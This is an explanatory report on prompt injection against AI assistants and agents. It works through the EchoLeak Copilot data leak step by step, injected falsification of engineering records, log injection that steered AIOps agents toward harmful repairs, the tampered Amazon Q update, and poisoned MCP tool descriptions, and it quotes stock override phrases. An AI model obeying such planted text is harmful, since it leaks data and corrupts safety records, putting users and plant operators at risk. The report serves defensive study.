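Models have become clearly better at resisting prompt injection in general tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and Opus 5 has since improved on that result. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resists direct injection well, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show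 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. A supplier's advisory or the output of a compromised auxiliary agent would reach a control-room crew in much the same way.

A current model would probably do better in the simulated control room than Haiku 4.5 did, but nobody has measured how much better. Guessing from other tests is risky, because Haiku resisted every forged notice about deleting files but lost the plant in more than half of the fresh sessions that used false authority. An operator considering a newer model would need to test it as the crew against attackers who can adapt to it, and run the same crew without an attacker for comparison.

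## Instructions hidden in documents, from office email to industrial specifications

The attackers in the simulated control room could read part of the crew's reply before writing their next message. Someone who hides an instruction in a document usually gets no reply, so the text has to work whenever a model reads it. Researchers have still made such instructions work, with very different results in two cases. EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025, let a stranger's email make Microsoft's office assistant leak internal data. In a 2026 experiment on industrial paperwork, hidden instructions got models to write false values into technical records. Neither case involved a control room, so neither shows how often an attack on a plant would succeed.

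### EchoLeak, from the email to the fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files and chat history. Outsiders cannot log in to it, but they can email its users. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security used such emails to extract data.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had placed in front of the model to block prompt injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

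The email then had to be among the passages Copilot retrieved. Many retrievers convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. An email on one subject occupies one point in this space, and few questions come near it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that the system would split into passages, each presented as guidance on a different everyday office subject and each carrying the same instructions. Ravia did not know which retriever Copilot used, but the email came up in response to questions on various topics.

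EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click a link or open the email. However, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the prompt.

Once the instructions were in its context, the model followed them. It picked out the most sensitive information there and wrote it into a web address belonging to the attacker. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it.

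The attack also needed a way to send the data out, because writing an address does not transmit anything. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers wrote an image's address this way, and browsers load images automatically. The browser would only load images from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own service. The email also included an instruction not to cite it, so the employee would see no sign of the source.

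*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from public information and proposes defences. The table matches some of these defences to the boundary that failed at each stage.

| Stage | Trust boundary that failed | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Between outside email and the model's input | Better detection of injected text, including disguised forms |
| Retrieval | Between outsiders' text and internal files | Use only internal sources unless the user asks for external ones |
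| Compliance | Between text to read and instructions to follow | Tag external text as having no authority |
| Route out | Between the model's answer and the internet | Strict lists of permitted addresses, and user consent for outside requests |

The retrieval defence looks the strongest of these, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Tagging is weaker, because role tags did little to determine the models' internal representations in experiments by Ye and colleagues. Reddy and Gujral's ratings of the defences do not help in choosing between them, because their paper refers to "our tests" but also states that they ran no experiments.

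According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft began to fix it in April, and a change to Microsoft's servers in May completed the fix. Customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, under the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. EchoLeak was a working attack on a widely used product, but according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the advisory states that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

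The fix closed these gaps but did not remove the underlying weakness. On the day of disclosure, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* covers another flaw, also fixed, that let an attacker use command injection to extract information from the same assistant, though the notice does not explain the mechanism. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on", and Google's security staff expect to keep working on it in their own office software.

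### An experiment on specifications and compliance records

EchoLeak mainly threatened confidentiality. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces a catalogue entry that rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity, meaning the correctness of data. In engineering documents, integrity often matters more than confidentiality. A valve's pressure rating, for example, is seldom secret but must be correct.

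Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested whether injected text could corrupt records of this kind. They gave models six tasks:

- turning a component's datasheet into a standard product record
- summarising the hazards in a chemical's safety data sheet
- writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting terms from suppliers' quotes
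- writing quality-control reports from inspectors' notes
- classifying shipments for customs

Real documents for some of these tasks are not public, so the researchers had each of the study's five models generate one document per task from a template, then reviewed and edited the documents. The models were GPT-4o, three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a Claude Sonnet model that the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

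The researchers delivered the attacks either by hiding the instruction at a random place in the source document (a "passive" injection) or by adding it to the end of the prompt (an "active" one). In the notation of Ying and colleagues, passive injection alters the retrieved context C and active injection alters the user's request U. The researchers used five types of instruction. An override replaced part of the task, suppression left out required information, falsification changed a true value, a schema break altered the record's format, and exfiltration revealed something the record should not contain.

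Of 3,000 attack trials, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate varied much more between models than between tasks. It was 83.8% to 89.7% for the three small models, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude, while the rates by task ranged from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for product records and quality control. The next table gives the rates by type of attack. The suppression figure for GPT-4o is calculated from that model's average.

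| Attack type | Range across the six tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Suppression | 27–78% | about 63% | 5% |
| Schema break | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Exfiltration | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
| Override | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |

Falsification was the most successful type of attack in every task, reaching 97% for maintenance work orders, the task closest to running a plant. It also made up about 85% of the successful attacks on Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks ordinary because people do write notes in technical documents saying that a figure has changed, whereas an instruction to ignore all previous instructions is suspicious anywhere. Falsification will therefore be the hardest type for a model that has learned to recognise familiar attacks to detect.

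A supplier can normally change only the document, so the relevant overall success rate is the 57.0% for passive injections. Active injections, which succeeded 73.2% of the time, would require access to the prompt.

All these rates are best treated as approximate. A program counted an attack as successful if the output contained the text the attack was meant to produce. In one trial, Claude recorded the correct price and warned that the document contained an instruction to change it to $0.01. A search for the false price would find it in the warning, so Claude's 45% may be too high unless the scoring allowed for this. In another trial, Claude flagged a suspicious section but leaked its confidential reference number by repeating it in the warning. The paper also describes three variants of each instruction, which would make 4,500 attack trials, but it reports 3,000, which would fit two variants.

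Four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same documents. The ranking of attack types is more likely than the rates to hold for newer models, because the two strongest models were both most vulnerable to falsification.

### How a false value reaches the plant

Suppose the water utility needs to replace valve 12, and it uses a language model to turn datasheets into entries for its equipment register. The supplier's datasheet gives a maximum working pressure of 10 bar, but the file also contains a hidden instruction for any model reading it to record 16 bar.

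The model writes "16 bar" in the pressure field and calls no tool. T is therefore empty in the notation of Ying and colleagues, and the external gate that checks valve commands has no command to check. Ordinary software then imports the entry into the register, as it does with every other entry.

Months later, an engineer looks for a valve for a section of main where the pressure sometimes reaches 13 bar. The register gives the valve's rated pressure as 16 bar, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. A colleague uses the same entry to set the high-pressure alarm. If the utility has since improved its gate to refuse commands that would put a valve above its rated pressure, the gate will compare 13 with the attacker's figure of 16 and allow the command, even though its software is working correctly.

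By this stage the injected sentence is no longer in anyone's prompt, so a filter that inspects prompts for injections would find nothing. Each later reader sees a number in the utility's own register, which has more authority than a supplier's file.

Watson and colleagues tested only the first step, in which the model writes the record, and not whether later checks would catch the error. Some probably would. An engineer who knows the valve may notice the error, or a pressure test before the main goes into service may expose it. The study is evidence that false values can get into records, but it doesn't estimate how many would remain there long enough to cause damage.

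A dishonest supplier may prefer an injection to simply printing 16 bar on the datasheet, partly because the visible datasheet stays correct. An inspector who reads it finds nothing wrong, and the supplier can blame the utility's software. If the model reads several bids together, hidden text in one bidder's file could also change how the model describes a competitor's bid. A distributor or an intruder in the supplier's document system could add the text too.

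### Stealing data and corrupting records

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed all three, so removing any one would have stopped it. Corrupting the valve record requires no way to send data out, only malicious text and someone who later relies on the output.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel recommends Meta's popular "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session unless a human approves. A document converter with no private data and no internet connection would easily satisfy the rule and would still write 16 bar. Fogel says such rules help limit damage but are not complete defences.

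The two cases also differ in who sends the document. A company can decide never to use email from strangers to answer questions about internal projects, and Reddy and Gujral point out that this blocks EchoLeak by design. The utility cannot apply that rule to suppliers' datasheets, because the converter's purpose is to read them. It must accept each datasheet without letting the text change the task, and models do not reliably make that distinction.

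On the other hand, the utility knows who its suppliers are, and a supplier has a contract to lose, while a stranger can send a thousand emails from disposable accounts. The utility also keeps the original datasheet with the correct pressure, so it could find and reverse the error by routinely comparing the register with the datasheet. A company cannot recall stolen data, so corruption is easier to repair than theft, provided that somebody looks for it before an engineer uses the value.

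### Stored text that keeps working

Both attacks become more serious when the injected text stays in a store that the model searches repeatedly. An instruction in the contractor's work order at the utility affects one repair, but the same instruction in a maintenance guide could affect every repair for which the retriever returns that passage, whoever asks. Stored grid procedures and the descriptions of a model's tools can carry injected text in the same way.

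Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes two demonstrations. In the first, Morris II, a malicious email entered the database from which an email assistant retrieved its context. The assistant then wrote emails containing both sensitive information and the malicious prompt, so the attack could spread to other people's assistants. In the second, GeminiJack, instructions sat in shared documents or calendar entries until an employee's search retrieved them, and then caused the system to send data out. Google responded by separating two of its products.

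Morris II suggests a danger for the utility if its model writes maintenance summaries that go back into the document store. A false value from one datasheet can reappear in those summaries, which are internal documents. A rule that treats internal documents as trustworthy would then apply to the attacker's number. To prevent this, the utility would have to record which sources each summary drew on and trust the summary no more than the least trusted of them.

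### Injections found in the wild

The largest public measurement of prompt injection covers web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two search services brought the total to 15,387.

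The next table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model or degrading its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
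| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the injections in the web archive are part of a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their content. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to steal data, and most of those asked the model to reveal its system prompt.

The low number is reassuring about the public web, but not about targeted attacks. A search for typical phrases would have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a request to a person. It would also miss a sentence that only corrects a pressure rating. A web archive also does not contain company mailboxes or suppliers' files.

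Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that had to summarise the page. When the models received the page as plain text, they followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials, and the smallest models did so in 8.0%. The rate was 1.1% when they received the page's code or a structured snapshot, partly because the code was too long for some models to process. These rates are far below the 65.1% in Watson and colleagues' experiment, but the results don't conflict, because the web injections were mostly generic, whereas Watson and colleagues wrote theirs for the task and relied mainly on older or smaller models.

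Google scanned several versions of the same archive and reached a similar conclusion. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. Detections that it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not publish the underlying counts, so the absolute size of the increase is unknown.

Security vendors, which sell protection against these attacks, report more alarming cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam page with hidden text meant to get its advertisement past an AI reviewer. The team counted 22 techniques for building such attacks, but knew of no confirmed case in which one had fooled a deployed advertisement checker. Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection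 in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Forcepoint published ten examples found on live sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thinks that templates shared between sites point to organised tools.

The vendor case most like the valve record is an invoice described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), which reports findings from the email-security company Barracuda. Hidden text in the invoice told an AI assistant to list changing the supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. The assistant would not need a payment tool, because an employee who trusted the summary would make the change. Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that combined hidden instructions for the assistant with an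 ordinary lure for the recipient, but did not say how widespread it was.

People have also hidden instructions in documents that the recipient must accept. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two court cases. In Brazil, lawyers put a command in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and he lost his right to file electronically. Both attempts were clumsy, and the people responsible were easy to identify because their names were on the documents. A supplier who hid instructions in a document would be just as easy to identify if someone noticed them.

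Together, these reports show that people are planting instructions in web pages, emails and formal documents. They contain almost no confirmed cases of harm, but they would not include successful attacks that nobody noticed, so the amount of harm remains unknown.

### Use and exposure in government

Public bodies run many water systems and other essential services, and their office staff have quickly adopted language models. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

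The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit separate from CISA, judges in *Prompt Injections* (2026) that prompt injection attacks are "likely an increasing threat" to state, local, tribal and territorial governments because of the models' widespread adoption, their weakness and attackers' intentions. It cites open-source reporting for its statement that attackers are already testing prompt injection, but gives no count of attacks on governments.

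The Center for Internet Security's announcement, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), claims more than the report's evidence supports. It refers to real-world examples in which attackers stole data and manipulated tools, but several of the examples that Help Net Security takes from the report, including Morris II, are researchers' demonstrations. The report supports the conclusion that governments are exposed, but not that attackers have often succeeded against them.

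Its recommendations are sensible either way. They include limiting what AI tools can reach, keeping an inventory of the data and systems they use, and requiring a person's approval before a tool runs code or makes a high-impact change. But none of these would necessarily stop the false pressure rating, because the converter needs little access and writing one entry in a register is unlikely to look like a high-impact change.

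### From the office to a critical system

The weakness carries over to the utility, because its model reads outsiders' text as Copilot does. The effect of file conversion carries over too. Khodayari and colleagues found plain text the riskiest format, which they attribute to the loss of signs that an instruction was hidden. Watson and colleagues gave their models plain text files. A utility that converts suppliers' PDFs to text may unknowingly remove the same signs, since white letters on a white page become ordinary words. Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements before the model reads a document. The utility could also compare the converted text with what a person sees on the page. Neither measure helps against a visible sentence that looks like a normal technical note.

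Approved lists warrant as much suspicion in a plant as in an office. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved domain, and Fogel reports that in some attacks on agents, lists of permitted commands made the attacker's work easier because the commands were already approved. Like the utility's gate, such a list provides no check on whether the reason for an action, or the number in it, is genuine.

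EchoLeak's last stage, which sends the stolen data out, would fail in a control network that accepts no outside connections and loads no web images. But a language model usually sits in the business network, where an attacker may find both an internet connection and diagrams of the plant's network.

The success rates do not carry over to industrial systems, because none of these tests included an operator, a physical process or the independent protections that a plant should have. A false value must pass more checks to burst a pipe than to corrupt a summary, but an error that gets through can injure people.

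The repair would also differ from Microsoft's, which changed its own servers and protected every Copilot customer at once. If the utility replaced its document converter with a perfectly secure one, the register would still list valve 12 at 16 bar. Someone would have to trace every value the old converter had written, check it against the original datasheet, and find the alarms, purchase orders and gate rules that depend on it. That is practical only if the register stores the source of each value from the start. For safety limits, the utility should also require a second source that did not pass through the same model, as Watson and colleagues recommend in calling for cross-referenced sources of truth.

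## Attacks through monitoring data and plug-ins

Agents that look after computer systems, unlike the water utility's document converter, which reads a datasheet once when someone gives it the file, read new error messages and performance figures all day. Outsiders can cause some of this text to appear. The agents also depend on integrations, which are connections to outside software or data, including monitoring feeds, plug-ins and tool servers. In 2025, researchers used error messages to make such agents choose harmful repairs in 90% of trials, and an intruder got destructive instructions into a released update of Amazon's coding assistant. The evidence on both kinds of attack comes from IT systems, websites and coding software, not from control rooms.

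### How an outsider writes in a log

Organisations monitor their computers through telemetry, which consists of logs (records of single events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of a request through several services). AIOps ("AI for IT operations") uses AI to detect faults from this data and repair them. Typically, an alert starts an AI agent, which queries the telemetry, works out a cause and proposes a repair. A person or another agent then carries out the repair.

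*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can use the target system's public website but has no special access and does not know how the system works internally. The attacker cannot edit the logs but can cause errors, which well-designed software records together with the input that caused them. If a visitor to a social network asks to follow a user who does not exist, the log may include the name the visitor typed. A request for a missing page leaves the requested address in the log.

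The researchers automated the attack. A crawler lists the site's pages and forms, and a fuzzer sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can change. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. More than 100 errors within a minute also triggered an alert, which activated the agent.

The attacker's text gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and then a repair that fits it. In one run, the text blamed an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a package source the attacker controlled. The agent first looked at network and memory figures, then fetched the web server's logs, found the text and adopted its explanation as the diagnosis. The agent also added the server's exact version number, which was not in the attacker's text. Someone reviewing the repair would therefore see accurate internal details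 supporting it.

Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", because the attacker offers the agent an easy way to finish the task it already has. The text looks like evidence about a fault because it contains no instruction to abandon that task. The researchers also tried ten familiar injections, such as requests to ignore all previous instructions, in the setting where their own attack had worked best. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of those trials.

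### How often the agents chose the harmful repair

The experiment combined three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, with five trials of each combination, or 180 in total. The average success rate was 90%.

| What varied | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
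| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Add a malicious package source | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |
| | Return to a version with known flaws | 93% |

The hotel application was the hardest to attack because the only text from outsiders in its telemetry was the web addresses in its traces. Web addresses encode spaces and punctuation, which garbled the attacker's sentences. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o partly because it more often detected that the log entries made no sense.

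An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. The 90% is therefore the rate of harmful diagnoses and recommendations, not of compromised systems. A language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. An engineer might refuse to install software from an unknown source, although the attackers' text is designed to look reasonable to engineers too. The experiment did not test this because it had no human reviewers.

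The commercial filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the attack texts, and DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%.

### Masking what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that replaces the telemetry fields outsiders can fill instead of trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, the owner runs the same crawler and fuzzer with a harmless marker instead of an attack, then searches the telemetry for the marker. For each kind of entry that contains it, a language model writes a template that separates the fields an outsider can fill from the rest. Once the agent is running, ordinary software uses these templates to replace each of those fields with a label such as "User#12" before the agent reads the entry. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user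 caused many errors. Staff can still read the original entries.

None of the attacks succeeded against this defence. The agent solved 17 of 36 ordinary fault-finding runs with the defence and 18 without it, so masking reduced performance only slightly. This was not a demanding test, however, because the agent failed half the runs even without masking.

The attack test favoured the defence because the same tool had found the fields to mask and carried out the attacks. Another attacker might find a field that the tool missed. However, the owner can look for such fields in the application's source code, which an outsider usually cannot read, and add them to the list. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the templates by hand. They also acknowledge that the defence may fail on entries with no regular structure and does not cover an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools.

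Masking works here because diagnosing a fault seldom requires text from outsiders. Security teams do need that text, because their logs record what attackers did. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested language models on such logs and found, as Pasquini and colleagues did, that blunt overrides had no effect. Summaries were much more vulnerable than classifications or recommended repairs, which is a serious weakness if the next analyst reads the summary instead of the log.

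Masking would not protect the water utility's sensor summaries either. An intruder with access to their supplier's account could report steady pressure at the hospital while the real pressure falls. The false report contains no instruction, and masking the number would remove evidence the assistant needs. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested a similar attack on software analysis, in which a tool returned false data about how the parts of a program call each other. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each accepted the false data in all 30 trials. This is not a fault in the models if nothing in the data showed that it was false. At the utility, a second gauge with a separate connection could expose the error.

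### Cloud logs and newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models, some of them newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 32 attack texts in Amazon cloud logs and similar records. Each model received each text five times and had tools that recorded its commands without running them. The next table covers five of the models, with results for harmless logs in the last column.

| Model | Ran the attacker's exact command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command, harmless logs |
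|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet never ran the attacker's exact command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs, so the attacks probably still affected what it did. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with attacks, so its 15.6% rate is weak evidence that the attacks affected it. Llama ran dangerous commands on almost half of the harmless logs, so it would be unsafe for this job even without an attack. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text and calls this method brittle.

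When Shah told the models to report their findings without executing any fixes, the rate of exact matches fell sharply, to 30.0% for Llama and to between 0% and 1.9% for the other seven models. An owner who wants only a diagnosis can go further and give the agent no tools that change anything.

The wording of the attack also mattered. GPT-4o did not follow a blunt override in any of five trials, but it ran a command in all five trials of another text, which cited an invented standard operating procedure. A plant has many real procedures whose numbers and style an attacker could imitate. Placing the texts in log entries also helped them evade filters. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside the log entries.

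### The Amazon Q update

In the log attacks, the software around the model worked as its developers intended. In July 2025, an intruder changed the software of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor VS Code.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's automatic build system used a GitHub access token with unsuitable permissions. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code on GitHub, and the release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0.

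According to Shah, the code contained instructions for the assistant to delete stored data, shut down virtual servers and remove user accounts in Amazon's cloud. The bulletin does not describe these instructions. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a catalogue entry for the flaw, explains that the code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line program. A syntax error made the call fail. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed no services or customer systems.

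AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to stop using it, because existing installations still contained the inactive code. In the first version of the bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS wrote only that someone had attempted a change. In the version updated on 25 July, it acknowledged that the extension had carried the malicious code to customers.

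Customers escaped harm because the intruder made a mistake, not because a safeguard worked. If the call had succeeded, the assistant would have received the intruder's instructions as its task. The intruder would have controlled the user's request (U in the notation of Ying and colleagues) by changing the software that submits it. Even a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would have treated these instructions as coming from its user.

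A malicious extension may not need a language model to do damage, since its code may be able to use the programmer's credentials directly. Training the model better would therefore not have solved the problem. The measures that address it are narrower permissions for the token, human review before each release, and cloud accounts that cannot delete important data without a second approval.

### Plug-ins that change after approval

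Amazon Q's customers had chosen an extension from a company they trusted, but an update made it dangerous. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) describes two other cases from 2025. A package called postmark-mcp behaved properly for 15 versions before an update made it send the messages it processed to an unauthorised address. The other case was a flaw known as MCPoison, which caused coding agents to keep trusting a tool configuration they had approved even after someone changed the program it ran.

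Rostamzadeh and colleagues then built tool servers that return correct results for a set number of calls before they start to attack. Some attacked by omitting information or reversing values in their results, and others tried to get the agent to reveal secrets. The attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A defence that learns the server's normal behaviour during the initial period reduced this to 42.7%, which is still far too high for it to be the only protection. Testing a server before approval would not reveal such an attack, because the server would still be behaving normally.

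An attacker can also exploit mistakes in a plug-in without tampering with it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 tool servers. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes another problem, which Amazon found in the software behind its Q plug-ins. If a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically.

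### How a tool's description can direct other tools

Many integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. For each tool, a tool server sends a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the values the tool needs. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's software typically puts all this into the system prompt. The model then uses the descriptions as guidance on which tool to use and how. Anyone who writes a description can therefore add text to the part of the prompt that the developer normally controls, which Ying and colleagues call S.

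A tool's description can affect how an assistant uses other tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a banking assistant to transfer money. The assistant has an account-backup tool whose poisoned description includes an instruction to email account details to a certain address before any transfer. The assistant sends them with its legitimate email tool and never calls the backup tool. Inspecting the backup tool's code or output would reveal nothing wrong.

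At the water utility, the description of a weather plug-in could state that the valve function requires the old main to be closed first. The assistant might then propose closing valve 12 before opening valve 7, even though the request had nothing to do with the weather.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording matters. WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools to a visitor's agent. The researchers assumed the attacker controlled a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, which could add or replace tools. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for an online order and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

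| What the attacker did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Described the added tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Put that instruction in a description of 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| Replaced a real tool during the session | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
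| Registered a false tool under the real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

Adding a neutral tool did no harm because the agents ignored it. When a sentence described the tool as a required step, they often used it and usually still completed the task, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. Replacing a real tool worked almost every time because the model saw only a tool with the expected name. The replacement usually disrupted the task, but Lee, Chang and colleagues point out that a malicious tool could imitate the real tool's replies.

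The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test with a single scenario, marking the tool as "read-only", with no instruction in the description, produced a success rate of 87%. A similar condition across all four scenarios produced a rate of 6%. The smaller test used a tool name that sounded like part of an office workflow, which may explain some of the difference.

Two simple defences each reduced the success rate of the attacks they targeted to zero. The first prevented replacement by tying each tool's name to the source that had registered it and refusing the same name from any other source. The second countered misleading descriptions by restricting what data third-party tools could receive. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The second defence would not protect the utility from the poisoned weather plug-in, because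 that attack changes the order of valve commands and does not need to receive data.

Other experiments suggest that altering a familiar tool works more often than adding a new one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, ran 32 attacks on eight older models and checked the resulting files and logs for damage. Altering the description of a tool the agent already had worked in 95.2% of trials, compared with 82.8% for adding a new tool. Poisoned descriptions can also keep an agent from finishing its task. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives an example in which a description included an instruction to refresh the database connection after opening it. The refresh broke the connection, so the agent kept retrying and never completed the query.

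Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAL* that simple poisoned descriptions lose most of their effect as the agent's record of earlier steps grows, though optimised text can remain effective. A test of one short task may therefore overstate the danger of a crude attack on an assistant that runs for a whole shift, but a carefully prepared attack could still work late in the shift.

### Data, description and code need different defences

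A threat model that lists only "a compromised plug-in" is too vague to guide a defence, because the attacker may control the data the plug-in returns, its description or its code. The table applies these distinctions to the water utility.

| The attacker controls | Example at the utility | Suitable defences | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned data | Instructions in a fault report, or a false pressure reading | Mask outsiders' text where nobody needs it, and compare readings with an independent gauge | A field that nobody thought to mask, or an error in both gauges |
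| Description | The weather plug-in's rule about valve commands | Use only fixed descriptions that staff have approved, and plan valve work without unrelated plug-ins | A misleading sentence that staff approved |
| Code | An update to the valve plug-in that changes valve numbers | Control who can release updates, limit the plug-in's permissions, and check the final command outside the plug-in | Malicious code that reviewers missed and that stays within its permissions |

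Filtering returned data does not protect against a poisoned tool description, which the model may read before it calls any tool. Even an accurate description offers no protection if the plug-in's code does something else. Suppose the assistant correctly proposes opening valve 7, and the gate and the operator both approve. A malicious plug-in that then receives the command can send "close valve 12" to the controller. The utility's gate must therefore check the command after it leaves the plug-in. Otherwise the plug-in is part of the trusted computing base, and every update to it can break the claim that the assistant cannot cut off the hospital.

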